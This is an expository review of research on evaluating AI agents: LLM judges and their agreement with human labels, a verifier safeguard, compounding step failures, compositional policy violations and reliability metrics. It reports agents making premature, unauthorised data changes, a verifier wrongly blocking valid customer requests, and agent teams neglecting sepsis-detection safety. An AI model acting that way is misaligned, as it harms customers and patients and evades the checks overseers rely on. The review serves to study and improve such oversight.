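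Three runs per scenario leave a very wide margin of error. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested methods for calculating margins of error on simulated samples as small as three. The usual formula, based on the central limit theorem, fails badly at that size, and it gives a margin of zero when every run succeeds or every run fails. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian method instead.

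| Successes in three runs | Scenario | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cost | 0–56% |
| 1 | Slowdown | 6–79% |
| 3 | Storage | 44–100% |

The storage agent could therefore fail more than half the time despite its perfect record. These intervals also apply only to repeats of the same scenario, and results could be quite different on another storage problem.

Averages over three runs can also be misleading. The slowdown runs averaged 203.5 seconds, but none was close to that. The shortest took 72 seconds and the longest took 454, which means the third took about 85.

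Akshathala and colleagues note that they couldn't measure how well the system would recover from a fault, because their simulated environment was text-based. They also tested only one agent model, GPT-4o, at one temperature setting. GPT-4o is now old, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. If it was also the judge, its judging mistakes are a poor guide to those of current judges.

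### What the two judges cost

| | LLM judge | Agent-as-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 18,602 | 289,006 |
| Output tokens | 1,277 | 23,472 |
| Total cost | $0.06 | $0.96 |
| Total time | 14.7 s | 913.4 s |

The agent-as-judge cost 16 times as much as the LLM judge and took 62 times as long. The nine original runs cost about $0.56. The LLM judge added roughly a tenth to that, while the agent-as-judge cost more than the runs themselves. As You and colleagues explain, the costs of a judge that takes actions compound when later checks depend on the results of earlier ones. Nearly two-thirds of the agent-as-judge's cost came from the slowdown scenario, where it had several agents to test. The audit was still cheap in absolute terms, running 33 tests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar.

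Akshathala and colleagues recommend the LLM judge for continuous monitoring and the agent-as-judge for audits before deployment. This makes sense on cost but is harder to defend on accuracy, because the LLM judge scored the slowdown runs 100% and so would not have alerted anyone. Checking whether the agent opened the policy before acting would have caught a problem in every one of those runs, and a live service could run this check without a gold answer for each request.

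You et al. suggest a similar division of labour, using light checks for most cases and bringing in tools, more agents or human reviewers when the evidence is weak. That works only if the light check indicates when its evidence is weak, and a score of 100% gives no such indication.

An acting judge can also grade the original runs, which would have been a better test here. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 516 labelled runs from 155 tasks. For tasks involving files, databases and office software, they replayed each run to recreate its final state and let the judge inspect that state. For web searches, the judge could look things up online.

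| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

The benefit of giving the judge access to the environment depended heavily on the task. For GPT-5 mini, it added 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on databases. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without tools than GPT-5 mini did with them, so using a stronger model may sometimes help more than building a more elaborate judge.

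## When several evaluators score the same runs, how often do they disagree, and which is right?

Nobody had independently labelled the cloud-operations runs, so when the log checks and the LLM judge conflicted, it was hard to tell which was right. Im provides independent labels for a larger experiment, in which four automatic evaluators scored the same 2,160 customer-service runs and two people labelled a sample of 120.

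### The four evaluators

The runs cover 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Agents based on gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini attempted each task three times under each of four conditions, one without safeguards and three with a growing set of them. Every run then received four verdicts:

- **Native scoring** is the benchmark's own specification check.
- **The judge** is gpt-4.1-mini, which reads the transcript and returns pass or fail. Im asked it twice about each run and counted a split as a pass.
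- **The judge with the policy** uses the same model and prompt, plus the full policy document.
- **The boundary evaluator** is a simple rule that compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the data, and whether the agent made one.

The judge's input also included the simulated customer's instructions, which a live service wouldn't have. The instructions describe what the customer wants, so they may have made the judge more likely to pass runs in which the customer got it.

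The boundary evaluator takes its name from the commit boundary, the moment when the database changes. A task expects a change if its gold action list contains at least one call to a tool that changes data. The two facts give four possible labels:

| | Agent changed the data | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task expects a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task expects no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

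Correct actions and correct refusals pass, and the other two fail. The rule requires no model call. "Correct action" means only that something changed, so an agent that cancels the wrong reservation also gets that label.

Without safeguards, the agents made premature commitments in 58 of 300 airline runs (19.3%) and 2 of 240 retail runs (0.8%). The airline tasks include many more requests that the agent should refuse, which may explain the difference.

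### A judge that agrees with itself

The judge was far more consistent with itself than it was with native scoring.

| Pair | Same verdict | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Native scoring and judge | 56.2% | 49.6–62.7% |
| Native scoring and boundary evaluator | 76.1% | 70.0–82.0% |
| Judge and boundary evaluator | 78.2% | 73.2–82.9% |
| Judge and itself | 98.2% | 97.5–98.8% |

The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed (92.3%). It failed only 17 runs that native scoring passed.

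These counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all runs. A rule that passed every run would have matched native scoring 53.4% of the time, only about three percentage points less often than the judge did. Cohen's kappa between the judge and native scoring is about 0.07, so they agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The judge's kappa with itself is about 0.8, so its consistency doesn't come merely from passing nearly everything.

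Other work has also found verdicts that are stable but doubtful. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges that choose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for repeatability, yet both favoured one position. An unbiased judge that sees each pair in both orders should pick the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points.

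A stable judge may also keep its verdict when the right answer changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with edited scientific claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the meaning, for example by extending a result from one basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should alter the verdict. With cut-offs chosen to keep the judges stable, seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't alter it, but changed it on only 31.9% of those that should.

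### What the human labels show

Native scoring can be wrong too, so a disagreement with it doesn't prove that the judge made a mistake. The two reviewers answered three questions about each run in the sample:

- **Task:** did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse an illegitimate one?
- **Policy:** did the agent comply with the policy?
- **Commitment:** did the agent change data when it should have, and leave it alone when it shouldn't?

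They saw the policy, the customer's situation, the full transcript and the results of any data-changing calls, but not the gold, the evaluators' verdicts or which agent had produced the run.

Im chose the 120 runs to cover different kinds of disagreement, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs. The table shows how often each evaluator matched the human labels. Im reports errors on the task question as shares of all runs, and the last two columns convert them to shares of the bad runs and of the good runs.

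| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Commitment | Bad runs passed | Good runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 16% | 20% |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 50% | 3% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 88% | 0% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 92% | 3% |
| Passing every run | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 0% |

On the task and commitment questions, native scoring matched the reviewers most closely. It still failed about a fifth of the good runs, which is expected when a benchmark's gold sometimes contains errors or allows only one of several reasonable answers. Im used every task without correcting or excluding any.

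The judge did barely better than a rule that passes everything. Adding the policy raised its agreement on the task question by about four points but did not significantly change its agreement on the other two questions.

The two reviewers who labeled the runs were Im and a colleague at the same company, which is a weakness. They disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 runs, and settled 80 of the 360 labels by discussion. Im repeated the comparison using only the labels they had independently agreed on. Native scoring still beat the judge by 27.9 points on the task question and 21.8 on commitment, so the discussions don't explain the gap.

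### What the boundary evaluator misses

The reviewers confirmed 11 premature commitments in the sample. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im suspected that shortening the transcripts might have caused this, because 57 of the 120 exceeded the judge's length limit. With the full text, the judge still passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

The boundary evaluator caught every confirmed premature commitment, but the definition of "confirmed" guaranteed that result. Im counted a premature commitment as confirmed when the reviewers called the commitment decision wrong and the agent had made a change that wasn't in the gold, and the second condition is the boundary evaluator's own rule. Native scoring had a similar advantage, because such a change normally leaves the database different from the gold.

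The judge's failure on these runs is still evidence, but there are only 11 runs. The 95% Wilson interval for 11 passes out of 11 is 74–100%, and some of the runs may be attempts at the same task, which would increase the uncertainty.

A fairer test of the boundary evaluator uses all 53 runs in which the reviewers judged the commitment decision wrong. The evaluator caught 24 of them, made up of the 11 premature commitments and 13 runs in which the agent failed to make a required change. Native scoring caught 40, the judge caught 8, and the judge with the policy caught 9.

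In 25 of the 29 runs that the boundary evaluator missed, the task required a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. In the other four, the gold answer must have been no change and the agent made none, since that is the only other way to pass. The reviewers evidently disagreed with the gold answer in those four runs. The boundary evaluator also failed 6 of the 67 runs in which the reviewers approved the agent's decision.

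Its results are good for such a simple rule, but unlike the judge, it receives information about whether the agent should change any data. Im didn't test a judge that had this information, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge would have used it correctly.

### A stronger judge

Im also gave the 120 full transcripts to gpt-4.1 and to GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable reasoning model.

| Evaluator | Premature commitments passed (of 11) | Wrong commitment decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
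|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

"Fully correct" means that the final human labels were positive on all three questions.

Sol without the policy was clearly better than the smaller judges, matching the human labels on the task question in 73.7% of runs, compared with 60.4% for gpt-4.1-mini on the same transcripts. The boundary evaluator scored 2.9 points higher than Sol, but the interval for that difference runs from 14.0 points in its favour to 8.2 in Sol's, so either could be better. Native scoring was significantly better than Sol on both the task and commitment questions.

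With the policy, Sol caught all 11 premature commitments but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. Its agreement on the task question fell to 58.0%. A rule that passes every run would achieve about the same agreement, but Sol's errors were now false fails instead of false passes.

### Stricter without being more discerning

Adding the policy led Sol to fail 17 more of the runs with wrong commitment decisions, but also 29 more of the fully correct ones. A judge can produce this pattern just by failing runs on less evidence of a problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate this strictness from the ability to tell good work from bad.

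In that theory, a judge forms an impression of how suspicious each run is and fails those above a cut-off. The impressions of good and bad runs form two overlapping bell curves. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, and the criterion c describes where the cut-off lies:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of bad runs that the judge fails, F is the share of good runs that it fails, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower c means a stricter judge. The published counts give these values for Sol:

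| | Without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|
| H: wrong commitment decisions failed | 34 of 53 (64%) | 51 of 53 (96%) |
| F: fully correct runs failed | 11 of 55 (20%) | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| Discrimination d′ | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Criterion c | 0.24 | −1.19 |

The criterion moved a lot while discrimination stayed almost the same, so there is no sign that the policy made Sol better at separating good runs from bad ones. The sample is too small to rule out a modest change, because catching one more or one fewer bad run would shift the second d′ by 0.2 to 0.3.

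This is why catching all 11 premature commitments is, on its own, only weak evidence that an evaluator is accurate. The small Llama judge that Mohammadi tested caught 99% of planted faults by flagging nearly every run.

Longer instructions can have this effect in other settings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 judge designs for classifying answers. Its measure of leniency fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with the longest one, although accuracy was similar.

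One possible explanation is that a policy gives the judge a long list of requirements, and the judge fails a run unless it finds evidence that the agent met every one. Im's experiment doesn't test this explanation, but *Beyond Accuracy* proposes a similar mechanism for judges that read longer records of an agent's work.

Showing judges the correct answer doesn't always help. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges score sequences of tool calls with and without the reference sequence, then compared their scores with a program's. Seeing the reference lowered agreement with the program by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges relied on the reference too heavily.

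A better experiment would ask the judge for a graded score, because Chen and colleagues show that comparing judges at their default cut-offs can favour the worse one. With scores from Sol, both with and without the policy, an evaluator could set a cut-off for each version so that both fail the same share of good runs, then see which catches more bad runs.

### What does a verdict on policy compliance mean?

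Some of the 40 correct runs that Sol failed may contain real breaches of the policy. After a first round of labelling, the reviewers decided to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, so an agent that made a mistake and corrected it counted as compliant. A judge given the policy might still fail a run for the original mistake, or for a near miss that the final state doesn't reveal. Sol's reasons for those 40 verdicts would show how many were wrong and how many reflected a stricter reading of the policy.

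The automatic evaluators did worst, relative to a simple baseline, on policy compliance. Calling every run compliant matched the human labels 68.8% of the time, and none of the four evaluators in the main comparison did better. Sol with the policy matched the labels only 46.0% of the time.

The reviewers also disagreed often. After they met and settled on the final state as the criterion, their raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%. Kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306, but Gwet's AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595. Both statistics correct for chance agreement, but in the second round the estimate of it was about 63% for kappa and about 36% for AC1. Whether the meeting improved agreement beyond chance therefore depends on which statistic one trusts.

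A second expert relabelled some of the web-agent runs that Lù and colleagues studied, and the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time. In that study, side effects were much harder to judge than success. A GPT-4o mini judge was right 61.5% of the time when it reported success, but only 7.2% of the time when it reported a side effect.

If competent reviewers read a rule differently, a single "correct" label records how they settled the disagreement. An evaluator that matches the label has predicted how they settled it, which isn't quite the same as detecting a violation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that some items have no single correct rating, and finds that the usual validation methods can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that combining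 human ratings into one label can make LLM judges appear to match or surpass people in evaluations of code summaries and commit messages.

Narrower questions give a verdict a clearer meaning. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*, generated conversations in which a simulated agent followed altered guidelines at known points, so they knew which turns broke which rule. The judge received the original guidelines and had to identify the rule that applied to each turn and say whether the agent had broken it. These are the results for 85 airline conversations:

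| Judge | Compliant turns fully correct | Violations detected | Whole conversations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.1% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.2% | 81.8% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 50.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-8B trained for this task | 88.6% | 88.5% | 51.5% |

A compliant turn counts as correct only if the judge also names the right rule, so the errors in the first column aren't all false alarms. Yang and colleagues looked for violations that an LLM judge had missed, so the violations are hard to detect.

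GPT-5 detected about four in five violations, so judges can apply a policy reasonably well when the question is specific. Across all three domains, 70% of the violations it missed came from matching a turn to the wrong rule. On compliant turns, it sometimes invented requirements, such as demanding exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase. Sol may have made similar mistakes with the airline policy.

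Im recommends turning policy clauses into conditions that a program can check against the trace, and separately marking the clauses that are open to interpretation. A failed condition then identifies the rule and event involved. For the ambiguous clauses, reporting how reviewers split would be more honest than reporting only a pass or fail.

### Safeguards that blocked valid requests

The safeguards in Im's experiment were meant to prevent premature commitments. A gpt-4.1-mini verifier checked each proposed change to the data. In the first of the three safeguarded conditions, the software only recorded any objection from the verifier and let the change go ahead. In the second, the agent could revise a rejected change up to twice, after which the last version went ahead. In the third, the software blocked a change that still failed and ended the run.

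Even the full set of safeguards did not significantly reduce premature commitments. The largest change in overall success was a decrease, in the retail tasks with the gpt-4.1 agent. There, 17 runs that had succeeded without safeguards failed with them, while only 4 changed from failure to success. The p-value was 0.03 but rose to 0.24 after correction for the eight comparisons Im made, so this difference could be due to chance.

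Im traced two of the retail failures to the verifier, which had rejected valid requests because it received an incomplete record. The software gave the verifier the latest 20 messages, cut each to 800 characters, and reduced the number of messages to eight if the total was still above 6,000 characters.

In one run, the agent tried to modify an order, which was allowed because the order was still pending. The order's status appeared only at character 950 of the tool result, in text the verifier never received. The verifier rejected the change five times, and the software ended the run. In the other, the customer had proved their identity early in the conversation, but that part was missing from the record. The verifier flagged the customer as unauthenticated, and the agent eventually gave up. The LLM judge passed both runs.

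The same fault could have affected many other runs, especially in retail, where 59.4% of tool results exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in the airline tasks. Im didn't measure how many runs it affected or repeat the experiment with a corrected verifier, so the results provide little evidence of how well properly built safeguards would work.

A similar fault had truncated tool results in the material prepared for the human reviewers, but an audit found it before labelling began. Testing the verifier beforehand on valid requests with long tool results would probably have exposed its fault too.

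## Can every component pass while the system fails?

Im's verifier rejected a valid request because its record was incomplete. The agent and the verifier each worked reasonably given the information available to them, but the interaction between them failed. Evaluators often score components separately, so it matters how well those scores predict the outcome of the whole run.

### Steps in series

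Suppose a run has n steps, every step must succeed, and each one succeeds independently with probability p. Then:

P(run succeeds) = p^n

With p = 0.99 and n = 50, this gives about 0.61. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would fail about two runs in five. To complete 95% of 50-step runs, it would have to get 99.9% of steps right.

The formula assumes that the last step is no harder than the first. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, keep the multiplication but let the failure rate rise as the agent's context fills up. In their illustration, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time, and each transaction adds 400 tokens to a 1,000-token task description. With c tokens in the context, a step succeeds with probability e^(−g), where:

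g = 0.002 + 0.000005 × c

The failure rate starts at about 1% and reaches 19% by the hundredth transaction. Over 50 transactions, the values of g add up to 2.90, so only 5.5% of runs succeed. If the failure rate stayed at its starting level, 64% would succeed.

Dividing the ledger among ten agents with five transactions each keeps every context short, but each handoff can lose information. With a 300-token summary and a loss of 0.02 per handoff, the chance of success is about 41%. Anchan and Sen chose plausible values for this example, but they also tested the approach on a real ledger task with one language model. Their predictions for the divided system were within 9 percentage points of its actual success rate at 20, 50 and 100 steps.

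### When steps affect each other

Agents can also correct their mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent repairs a share r of its failed steps, the effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p) × r. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.5, that rate is 0.995, and a 50-step run succeeds 78% of the time, compared with 61% without repairs.

Real recovery rates can be about that high. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks, and the agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help. On the desktop tasks, the rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A GPT-5 agent corrected 32.8% of its errors on a separate set of web tasks.

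Correcting only some errors didn't seem to help. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 18.0% of those in which they corrected only some, and 20.6% of those in which they corrected none. One uncorrected error may be enough to make a run fail. But the partly corrected runs had at least two errors each, so their tasks may also have been harder.

Uncorrected errors can make later ones more likely. Failed tool calls and their error messages stay in the agent's context, and *The Cost of Failure* (2026) finds that agents succeed less often when their context contains more of these failures. Hard tasks could explain part of this correlation, since they cause both early errors and failure on the task.

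An early mistake can also become an assumption that every later step relies on. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, 88 of them by Magentic-One or CaptainAgent teams. In those 88 runs, the mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven. When they changed their plan, they often changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

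The study includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often an early error ruins a run. Another limitation is that a Claude model did the labelling. It placed the start of the fault within one step of the mistake that humans had labelled "decisive" in 59% of the 88 runs, though the two labels don't mean quite the same thing.

In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that produced the answer never saw the real question. A check that compared each agent's work with the instructions it received could have passed every agent except the manager.

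Components that share an input can fail together, so multiplying their success rates also gives the wrong probability that all of them succeed. Suppose two reports each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and every error comes from a data file that both use. Both reports are then right 90% of the time, rather than the 81% given by multiplying 0.9 by 0.9. But both are also wrong 10% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

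In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) planted faults in scientific workflows, including in files that several results depended on. Across 60 test cases, a controller with fixed rules but no extra validation released 37 invalid results. It released none when every result was validated before release.

### Rules that no single step can settle

In all of these cases, something went wrong at a step or between steps. *Compositional Policy Violations* describes runs in which every step follows its own rule but the run as a whole breaks the policy.

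One example is an insurer that requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in losses over the past five years. An agent reads the first document and finds $210,000 in losses, so the referral check correctly passes the case. A later document adds a valid claim of $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but the check has already run, so the customer gets an automatic quote without a manager's review.

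In another example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per order without approval and up to $250 per day. It places three orders of $90 in one day. Each is within the order limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

A more accurate check on single orders wouldn't help. The permitted first order and the forbidden third order are both for $90, so a check that receives only the order must treat them the same. It also needs the amount the agent has already spent that day, and running the check at a different time wouldn't supply that. A monitor that keeps a running total could block the third order as the agent tries to place it, much as a monitor can record which reservations an agent has opened.

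The paper describes four types of violation, each with its own repair. All four can occur without anyone trying to evade the rules, despite names such as "laundering".

| Type | What happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold laundering | A total passes its check, then a later step pushes it over the limit | Repeat the check on the final total |
| Cumulative sum violation | Each action is within its own limit, but nothing checks the sum | Add a check on the sum |
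| Authority creep | Several steps remove items from a count until the case no longer goes to a senior reviewer | Recount from the original evidence |
| Context collapse | Each summary is faithful to the one before, but together they lose facts that would change the decision | Decide again from the original submission |

The general remedy is to recompute the relevant quantity from the original records just before the action takes effect. In the insurance case, the software would add up all the losses again before issuing the quote.

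This works only if the records still exist and belong to the right customer. It's also less reliable when the quantity depends on judgment, such as how many problems in an application are "material". If one language model makes that judgment and a similar model checks it, both may make the same mistake. For context collapse, deciding again from the full submission can take nearly as much work as handling the case without the agents.

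In the authority-creep example, an insurer must escalate any application with at least three material exceptions. The first step finds four possible exceptions, and later steps remove three of them: an address error, a duplicate loss, and a difference in floor area that is within the permitted tolerance. According to the paper, correcting a plain error doesn't count as authority creep. If the address and duplicate loss were plain errors, only the floor-area decision involved judgment, and restoring that exception would raise the count from one to two, still below the limit. The example breaks the policy only if the other removals also involved judgment.

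The paper proposes a detector but doesn't test it. Its two numerical examples prove that such violations are possible, but the paper doesn't measure how often any of them occur. Three of its four authors list addresses at a company, runctrl.ai.

### Why a team can act less safely than one agent

When several agents share a task, there may be no agent responsible for a requirement that applies to the whole system. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same Claude model in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, each single agent or team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

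It was impossible to meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught, and reaching the safety goal required treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. In a second task, a news recommender had to attract views while avoiding misinformation, and its safety score was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

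Each team had a project manager and eight coders, each assigned a separate part of the program. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

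Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A good safety result for a single agent, or for a team on a different task, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will behave.

A lower safety score doesn't necessarily mean the program malfunctioned, because the goals conflict and treating fewer patients costs less. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as the standard because it has all the information when it makes the trade-off.

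They attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so they accounted for 84% of the original gap.

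On the recommender task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12.4 to 10.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The sepsis result also has weaknesses. Sonnet knew each run's outcome when it labelled the behaviour, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The researchers also observed these behaviours without controlling them, so the 84% doesn't establish how much of the gap the behaviours caused.

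The evidence for the remedies is stronger, because the researchers assigned them to teams at random. One remedy made a single coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to edit any file. Another had the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. These are the average gains over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Set-up | Sepsis | News recommender |
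|---|---|---|
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Safety lead only | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification only | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable remedy. With it, teams outperformed the single agent on the sepsis task and closed about two-thirds of the gap on the recommender task. Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder to take responsibility for safety didn't close the gap either. The improvement on that task seems to have come from giving one agent both the duty to check the finished program and the authority to fix it.

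The coders tended to stay within their assigned parts, which is sensible for an agent following instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't grade the parts separately, but a check of each against its assignment could have passed all eight parts while the finished program missed many sepsis patients.

### Where failures between components concentrate

Many failures occur when an agent interacts with the software around it. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) classified failures that developers had reported on GitHub. Of 1,189 fully classified failures, 771 (64.8%) happened while the agent was carrying out an action, such as calling a tool or running code.

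The agent was mainly responsible for 39% of those 771 failures, and outside conditions for most of the rest. The same call can fail because the agent invented an argument or because it sent a valid request to a service that was down or had changed. An agent could pass a test with simulated tools even though the real service no longer accepts its requests.

These figures don't show how common each kind of failure is in practice, because developers can easily spot and report a broken connection, while a bad plan may go unnoticed. Of the 397 failures that Li and colleagues collected from research papers, only 14.1% fell into the same category.

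Handoffs between agents are another weak point. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which poor coordination between agents accounted for about a third of failures. In some of those cases, an agent withheld information or didn't ask for clarification. The report describes an insurance agent that passes on a claim as labelled fields, such as the policy number and incident date, instead of a paragraph that the next agent has to interpret. Labelled fields would make missing information easier to detect, but they wouldn't correct a wrong date. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that interactions between components can cause an accident even if every component works as designed, so checks on components can't replace a check on the whole system.

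### Failed checks in sound runs

A component can also fail its check in a run that turns out well. In one web task that Duan and colleagues describe, the agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the search form. It noticed the mistake, reopened the airline's site and resumed the search. A check on the typing step would correctly record an error, but the error did no lasting damage.

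Such errors are common in discussions between agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which agents based on open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B, exchanged answers over several rounds. Of 500 debates that ended with the correct answer, 91.2% contained at least one error.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
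|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination failure | 14% | 53% |
| Failure to recover or correct | 37% | 94% |
| Wrong framing of the question that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so finding one is weak evidence that the debate failed. The rate of failures to recover differed far more, but partly by definition, because a debate that starts with a wrong answer and never corrects it will end with a wrong answer.

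Some errors can't be undone. If an agent sends a customer's records to a stranger, that failed check is enough to fail the run. For other errors, an evaluator has to find out whether the agent corrected the mistake before it affected the outcome or broke a rule, because a veto on any error would reject 456 of the 500 successful debates. Component scores can help locate where a fault began, but rules about the whole run need their own checks, because the three purchase checks would average 100% even on a day when the agent broke its spending limit.

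## How do verdicts on single runs become a claim about reliability?

Even a correct verdict on a run describes only that run. An agent can handle a request properly and later fail on the same request, because a language model's output is partly random. A claim about reliability therefore requires repeated runs and a decision about what to measure across them.

### Why one pass says little about the next

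A single pass is compatible with a wide range of success rates, with a 95% Wilson interval of 21–100%. Even after 20 passes in 20 runs, the interval is 84–100%, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would pass all 20 about one time in eight.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes five repeat runs by a Claude Sonnet agent on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. The paper also compares repeat runs with a benchmark's recorded runs. Tasks with a recorded pass tended to score lower on the repeats, and tasks with a recorded failure tended to score higher. These changes almost cancelled out, so a benchmark's average can stay the same while many individual verdicts change.

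In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), 12 models attempted 73 aircraft-emergency tasks three times each. In 30.6% of the 876 combinations of model and task, the model passed some attempts and failed others. For ten of the models, more than half of the steps missing from a failed attempt appeared in another attempt by the same model at the same task.

### At least once, or every time?

Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent. Two measures describe what happens over k attempts:

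pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. An evaluator can estimate both from a limited number of runs by looking at every possible group of k runs. If an agent passes three runs out of five, nine of the ten possible pairs contain at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9. Three pairs contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.6 would instead give 0.36 for pass^2. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average, because it in effect pairs some runs with themselves.

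Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency, which is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

This is 1 for a task that the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one that it passes half the time. For example, hypothetical agent A passes the same half of the tasks on every run and fails the rest, while hypothetical agent B passes each task half the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
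|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 97% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 3% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

The evaluator has to calculate each measure task by task and then average the results. Raising the overall accuracy of 50% to the fifth power instead would give 3% for both agents.

A company could have its staff take the requests that agent A can't handle, but this wouldn't work with agent B, which could fail on any request. Agent B is more useful when a failed attempt does no harm and is easy to spot, as when a programmer tests several versions of some code and keeps one that works. An airline can't do the same with cancellations, since each attempt may change a real booking.

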